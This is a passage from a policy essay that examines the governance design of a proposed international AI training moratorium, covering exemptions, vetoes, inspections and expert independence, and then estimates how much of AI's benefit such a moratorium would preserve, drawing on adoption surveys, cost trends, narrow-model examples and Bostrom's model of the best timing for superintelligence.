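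Appeals are a bigger gap. The earlier version let governments appeal against excessive delays. The later one has only a general procedure for disputes between members. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and the Executive Council can then step in. If China refused the hospitals' run, Brazil would be appealing to a council on which China has a veto. The two powers are unlikely to let an outside panel overrule them, but they might accept one that could demand written reasons and publish its opinion.

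Publication would help with routine decisions too. The draft has the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China, but doesn't require it to tell the public what it approves. Pulse Uganda's *Studies of deadly flu virus once banned are set to resume* reports that after the virus-research pause ended, US officials approved two contested flu projects without announcing it, and did not explain why when asked. For an AI exemption, the technical body could publish the applicant's name, the purpose, the FLOP ceiling and the reasons for its decision. It should keep the code and data secret, since they might contain patient records or a training method that others could misuse.

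### A veto can also keep a run going

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement, and it does make the limits hard to loosen. But each council member can veto any decision of the technical body, and the draft makes no exception for orders to pause. If a checkpoint from an American company's exempted run showed dangerous abilities, the United States could veto the pause.

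The Director-General's emergency changes to the limits have a similar problem, because they lapse after 30 days unless both powers support them. Either power could therefore restore the old limit by withholding its support.

It would be safer to let either power stop a run and to require both to agree before it restarts. A government could abuse this to delay a rival's project, so it should have to give its reasons and face a review within a couple of weeks. A developer whose run was mistakenly stopped would lose time but could resume from the last checkpoint, while letting a dangerous run continue would be much harder to correct.

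Withdrawing an exemption achieves less for a model that has already been trained than for a chemical. If the Montreal Protocol's members refuse a CFC exemption, next year's production stops. But a trained model still exists after its exemption is withdrawn, and anyone with a copy can use it. The hospitals should therefore have to keep the weights on declared servers at least until the technical body has tested the finished model, so that the body can still order them to delete it.

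### Access to military sites

The draft allows different inspection methods for facilities that are sensitive for national security, such as more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who enter. Scher and colleagues would still require proof that nobody was doing dangerous AI work there. They concede that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if members thought the differences unfair. The draft doesn't define a sensitive site, so a government might try to protect a commercial data centre from full inspection by moving one military contract into it.

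The softer rules also conflict with the procedure for training. To fine-tune a model using more than 10²² FLOP, a military laboratory would need an inspector from the rival power on the premises, because the draft has no exception for sensitive sites. The simplest solution would be to ban such runs at sensitive sites. Armed forces could do their larger runs at an ordinary monitored site and bring the finished weights back, though they would then have to show inspectors the training data. They could still do small amounts of fine-tuning on their own premises without approval.

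A member that suspects secret training can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and no country would have to accept more than 20 visits a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, has a better rule. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against them within 12 hours.

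That convention's rules for protecting secrets are less useful here. They let the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors come in, but in a data centre the inspectors come to check those computers. The power meters and network limits suggested earlier for military chips would reveal less than a search and would not depend on a vote.

### Who influences the decision?

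The people who know most about a project usually want it to go ahead. The US government hired Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits for the virus-research review. The researchers Gryphon interviewed used both gain-of-function and safer methods, and it told the board that it had received few replies from scientists who used only the safer ones. At the same meeting, Tom Inglesby, a health security expert, argued that the benefits were overstated and mostly reflected supporters' views. According to NSABB, he wanted the government to fund such work only if "a disinterested party" could make a highly compelling case for it.

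Ron Fouchier, who had run one of the disputed flu experiments, doubted that any calculation would settle the matter. "In the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere," he told NPR, as KRCU (2014) reported. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but he was probably right about this. The hospitals' model would also require a judgment call, so it matters a great deal who makes it.

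Independent AI experts will be hard to find, because many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies or hope to. The Montreal Protocol's expert panel has a code of conduct and rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. UNEP says members adopted the latest versions in 2012. An AI body could copy these rules and also bar reviewers from working for an applicant for a few years after the review. It could pay a separate team to argue against each large application, which would partly make up for opponents who have less money or don't reply.

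The Director-General may be under more pressure than the reviewers. The draft gives the post a four-year term, renewable once, and reappointment would need the consent of both powers, which also pay the technical body's regular budget. A director who wanted a second term would have good reason not to refuse either government's favourite project. A single term of perhaps seven years would remove that incentive, but the body would still depend on the two countries' money.

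There can also be pressure to refuse exemptions. Finke points out that some actors may work to keep limits in place even after safe development becomes possible. For instance, a company that sold an older diagnostic model would have a commercial incentive to tell the technical body that the hospitals' new model was dangerous.

### Is it fair for two countries to hold the vetoes?

The hospitals' application shows how unequal the arrangement is. Brazil would need American and Chinese approval, but no Brazilian would have a say in an American or Chinese run. The two powers would also receive everything the technical body learned about the Brazilian project, although their own companies might compete with it. They could amend the agreement by themselves. Other members may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to follow their advice.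 A country that found this unacceptable could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects the existing balance of power. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and neither would join one that let other countries overrule it on national security. A small council can also react quickly as AI changes. They leave its final membership to negotiation and expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI may join.

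This is a good argument for giving the two powers a veto over any loosening of the main limits, since each would be relying on the other to stop. It is a much weaker argument for giving them a veto over a medical model in a third country. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 member states and decides by vote, and no member has a veto.

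Giving more members a veto would be fairer but would reduce the number of exemptions. If each member independently blocked one application in ten, two members would approve 81% of applications, five would approve 59%, and fifteen would approve only 21%. Deciding by vote instead of by veto would avoid this problem, but it would remove the guarantee that would persuade the two powers to join.

The rules could instead depend on the size and type of the run. An elected board could approve narrow scientific and medical runs by a two-thirds vote, up to a fixed ceiling of perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States and China would keep their vetoes over anything larger and over all general-purpose models. Brazil would then have to persuade a broad group of countries that its hospitals needed the model, and neither power could block the run just to protect its own companies. The two powers would have to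 trust the board to recognise a general-purpose model labelled as medical, so they would probably insist on having their own inspectors at the site and the right to order a temporary pause.

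## How much of AI's benefit would the permitted activities preserve?

Most of what people get from AI doesn't depend on exemptions, though the Brazilian hospitals would lose something useful if an inspector refused their model. Some benefits come from models people already use, and these benefits could grow as more people and firms adopt those models. Other benefits need models that nobody has trained yet, which a moratorium would delay or prevent unless they stayed under its limits or got an exemption. There is fairly good evidence on current use and some on how far it could spread, but very little on how much future models would add.

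### What people get from AI now

In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Six months earlier the figures were 50%, 28% and 13%, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Use is still spreading, though not very fast, and it is uneven across industries. In technology companies 44% of employees use AI daily, but in seven of the ten industries that Gallup tracks, the share is between 8% and 17%.

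In May, 65% of people whose employers had introduced AI told Gallup that it had a positive effect on their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. The gains seem to be in individual tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

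Companies show a similar gap between personal and wider benefits. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey. Of those who use AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% said AI accounted for at least 5% of profit and had a significant impact.

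All these figures are self-reported, and workers may overestimate the time they save. Profit is also a poor measure of social benefit, because competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers. The 37% figure is therefore weak evidence that AI does little good, and better evidence that most firms haven't yet changed much to use it.

### Could existing models do more good as they spread?

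Few companies report higher profits, possibly because they have not learned to use the models they have. If so, they would still have plenty to gain under a moratorium. Another plausible reason is that the models are not good enough, in which case firms would have to wait for better ones.

The McKinsey survey somewhat supports the idea that firms are slow to learn. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful 6% tended to redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. Other firms can mostly buy the same models, so the difference probably lies in how firms use them. The evidence is only suggestive, since successful firms may differ in other ways and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign. But Gallup found that only 26% of employees had heard a clear plan from their organisation for using AI.

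In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the models. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A moratorium on training wouldn't lengthen those trials, and if a government found a safe way to shorten them, patients would benefit sooner from drugs that researchers find with today's models.

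History also offers some support. In the earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, largely because they had to rearrange their factories around the motors.

Better models are still necessary. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Wider adoption won't fix that weakness. Better models can also remove some organisational obstacles. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, and if an agent can operate a company's old software, the company doesn't have to replace it.

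Adoption of AI agents shows both effects. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. Agents were improving quickly during that time, so better models may well explain some of the increase. But the share stayed at 22% among smaller companies, which could buy the same agents.

The survey also closed on 8 June 2026, before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. A moratorium that began now would leave these companies with considerably better models than the ones they had failed to profit from. On balance, existing models could probably deliver several times their present benefit.

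Existing models would stay more useful in some fields than in others. A model's built-in knowledge stops at the end of its training, while laws, medical guidelines and programming tools keep changing. Search tools and permitted post-training would help, but a ten-year-old model would probably still need a lot of patching.

### Would AI keep getting cheaper?

Price affects how widely existing models can be used. About 20% of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs had limited their use of AI.

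Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has so far fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

Luna is a new model, though, so a strict moratorium would have prevented OpenAI from training it. Roodman and Bye don't separate savings that require training a new model from those that need no training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing so. It finds that prices for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes this to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. A passage from the paper that appears in *The nature of LLM algorithmic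 progress (v2)* attributes a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms.

If a moratorium removed the whole contribution of algorithms, the remaining yearly fall would be:

5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7-fold, up to 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3-fold

Without algorithmic progress, the cost of existing models would fall 5-fold to 37-fold over three years, compared with 125-fold to 1,000-fold with it. The calculation is rough, partly because the threefold estimate comes only from open models. It may also be too pessimistic, because some better algorithms make an existing model cheaper to run without retraining.

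Competition alone can lower prices a lot. OpenAI announced Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On 30 July it cut both prices by 80%, as Woolf (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Without the cut, Luna would have offered worse value than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a company can't keep cutting the price of the same model this way, because the price eventually reaches the cost of the chips and electricity needed to run it.

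A moratorium might also permit some of the training that makes AI cheaper. A small new model that matches a large old one may fit under the limit, especially a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP like the one in the Sanders bill. But the same gains in training efficiency erode the limit, perhaps faster than the threefold yearly rate mentioned earlier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. The MIRI draft's research restrictions would help protect the limit, but users would lose part of the fall in prices, so negotiators can't fully preserve both cheap AI and a stable limit.

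### What narrow systems add

Researchers have already measured some benefits of narrow AI directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

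The trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and took about five years to produce these results. Hospitals elsewhere could adopt the same kind of system during a moratorium without anyone training a new model.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a better example of what new narrow training can add. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). An extra day gives people more time to evacuate. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found that up to early September the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than official five-day forecasts. The current model could stay in use under a moratorium. Its successors might fall below the limits or easily qualify for an exemption, since they would predict weather and not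 write text.

Screening and hurricane forecasting show that an exemption can protect benefits worth having, but they are success stories, so they are weak evidence about the average narrow system. Nobody seems to have estimated what share of AI's total benefit comes from narrow models, and it may be fairly small compared with the share from general-purpose assistants.

### What would need better general models?

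The strongest evidence that a moratorium would prevent large benefits comes from mathematics and cryptography. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026) refutes two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

One of these problems, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that for a list of n numbers, no method could do much better than about n² steps. The new method needs about n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, and ignoring any extra overhead, the saving is:

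(10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

That is less than 2%. The result matters a great deal to theorists because many other arguments relied on the old assumption, but it won't make computers noticeably faster.

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, have more obvious practical value. On 30 November the company published four papers based on an internal Claude model's work. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Governments and companies benefit from learning about weaknesses before they depend on a system, although attackers can also use AI to find them.

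Both results came from new general-purpose models, so a moratorium that began a year or two earlier would probably have delayed them. If a moratorium began today and allowed owners to keep running their existing models, mathematicians could go on using those models for years. But they would miss out on whatever only newer models could discover, which could be a lot given how much recent models have improved on their predecessors.

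How much benefit is preserved also depends on how long discoveries take to become useful. If a better model found a promising drug in 2029, patients might not receive it until well into the 2030s. Over ten years, a moratorium would therefore reduce finished products less than discoveries, unless better models would also have sped up testing and manufacturing.

### A ten-year calculation

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Call the present yearly benefit of AI one unit. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts:

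- Current use continues to produce one unit a year, or 10 units in ten years.
- The spread of existing models adds a yearly benefit that grows steadily from zero to 3 units, for a total of 15. This would happen if twice as many people used AI frequently and each got twice as much from it.
- New narrow models add a yearly benefit that grows from zero to 1 unit, for a total of 5.
- New general models add a yearly benefit that grows from zero to 4 units, for a total of 20.

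The assumption about the number of users is fairly cautious. Gallup's figure for frequent use rose by four percentage points in six months, and at that pace it would double in four years. The assumption about benefit per user is more of a guess.

Without a moratorium, the total is 50 units. A ten-year moratorium would preserve:

with no new models at all: (10 + 15) ÷ 50 = 50%

with exemptions for narrow models: (10 + 15 + 5) ÷ 50 = 60%

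The MIRI draft would fall between these results even if its technical body refused every exemption, because many narrow models are so small that they wouldn't need permission.

A shorter moratorium would preserve much more. Suppose it lasts three years, exempts narrow models, and only delays progress in general models by three years. New general models would then contribute 9.8 units in the decade instead of 20, and the share preserved would rise to about 80%.

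The assumption about new general models makes the most difference:

| Yearly benefit of new general models by year ten | Ten years, no new models | Ten years, narrow models exempt | Three years, narrow models exempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 71% | 86% | 93% |
| 4 units | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 20 units | 19% | 23% | 61% |
| 100 units | 5% | 6% | 52% |

The share of benefit preserved also depends on adoption, but varies over a narrower range. If new general models would have added 4 units a year by the end, a ten-year moratorium with exemptions would preserve 43% of the benefit if existing models didn't spread at all, and 69% if their spread added 6 units a year by the end instead of 3. The exemption adds ten percentage points to the share preserved in the main example, and would add 25 if new narrow models added 3 units a year by the end.

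Reasonable people disagree about which row of the table is right. Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow institutions suggests one of the first two rows, at least for the first decade. They also note that many AI chief executives expect a century of progress within a few years, which would mean the last row or beyond. Current surveys can't resolve this disagreement because they measure how people use existing models.

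The calculation counts only benefits, so a low percentage is not by itself a reason to reject a moratorium. A model that could multiply the benefits of AI a hundredfold could presumably also do enormous damage, so people who expect the most from future models often have the most reason to worry about them. Those who expect few benefits would lose little from a moratorium, but they may see no need for one.

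### Lives lost to delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that delay is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model counts only people who are alive now. They have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that building it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately. Building it now, compared with never building it, raises life expectancy if:

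(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A moratorium is a delay and not a permanent ban, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk. His formula for the best waiting time is:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

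These estimates assume a yearly death rate of 1/40 before superintelligence and 1/1,400 after it. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is more than nine years. If it starts at 20% and falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because the deaths during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk.

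In the same model, a five-year moratorium would raise average life expectancy if it cut the risk from 20% to below about 10%, even though about 12% of the people now alive would die during it. Its benefit therefore depends largely on whether safety researchers could halve the risk in that time using existing AI models.

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself. He expects a pause of months or a few years at that point to be worth more than the same pause earlier. On this view, a halt to frontier training today would come too soon. Scher and colleagues would reply that such a system is too dangerous to build, even for study.

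He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as a recession, secret projects, or a national security exemption that moves AI work into the military. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Medical progress from narrow AI or ordinary research would reduce the number of people who die waiting for superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would now. Exemptions for medical AI could therefore make a long moratorium easier to justify, although he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need trials and then time to reach everyone.

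That doubt also weakens the figure of 62 million deaths a year. A one-year moratorium would lead to that many deaths only if it delayed superintelligence by a full year, the superintelligence was safe, and its cures reached almost everybody at once. Any delay in testing or distributing the cures would occur with or without a moratorium, but it would mean that more people died of something else first and never benefited.

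Critics object more strongly to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges in a preface to the forum version that he set aside the goal of minimising existential risk and that other important factors would affect the best timeline. If future generations count, human extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the people now alive. Bostrom's 2003 work showed that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they reduced the risk.

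Governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so a model that counts only living people isn't an absurd guide to policy. But it averages over people who would make very different choices. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He adjusts for this caution and finds that the best waiting times get longer but the overall pattern stays the same. The adjustment doesn't give anyone the right to refuse the gamble. His argument seems strongest against an open-ended moratorium that also blocks medical AI, and much weaker against one that lasts a few years and exempts medical AI.

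### Who would bear the loss?

In a moratorium, AI companies would lose the chance to charge a premium for new abilities. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge one briefly when it first reaches a level of performance, before competition drives the price down. Customers would gain because companies would compete on price with their existing models, as OpenAI did when it cut the price of Luna.

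In return, the leading companies would save the cost of training the next model, and nobody could legally train a better one to overtake them. A company slightly behind the frontier might lose more, because it would be stuck there. The same is true of countries, which is one reason China might object to a moratorium that began while American models were ahead.

Chip makers would lose orders for training, and the MIRI draft would also restrict their research and their sales to non-members. Demand for inference would make up for some of the loss, and most of McKinsey's respondents expect their organisations to spend more on AI. But chips are also becoming more productive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Chip makers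 whose plans depend on ever larger training runs could well lose more than the laboratories, which would still have models to sell.

Within rich countries, a freeze would leave AI's benefits distributed as they are now until adoption widened. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that American employees who use AI are more likely than other employees to already have good jobs. Lower prices might help other workers, but today's models are of little use in many of their jobs.

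Poorer countries have the most to gain from the spread of existing models, since a cheap assistant is worth more where doctors and teachers are scarce. They could also lose the most from a long delay. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. However, they would have little say in whether anyone took the risk of building it.

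Members of a moratorium could compensate poorer countries fairly cheaply by paying for access to existing models. Suppose that 100 million people each received ten answers of 1,000 tokens a day. At Luna's reduced price of $1.20 per million output tokens, this would cost:

10¹² tokens a day × $1.20 ÷ 10⁶ = $1.2 million a day, or about $440 million a year

Answering the questions would add a little to the cost, and people would also need phones, internet connections and models that work well in their own languages. Post-training could improve the models' performance in those languages without exceeding the MIRI draft's limits, if someone collected enough text.
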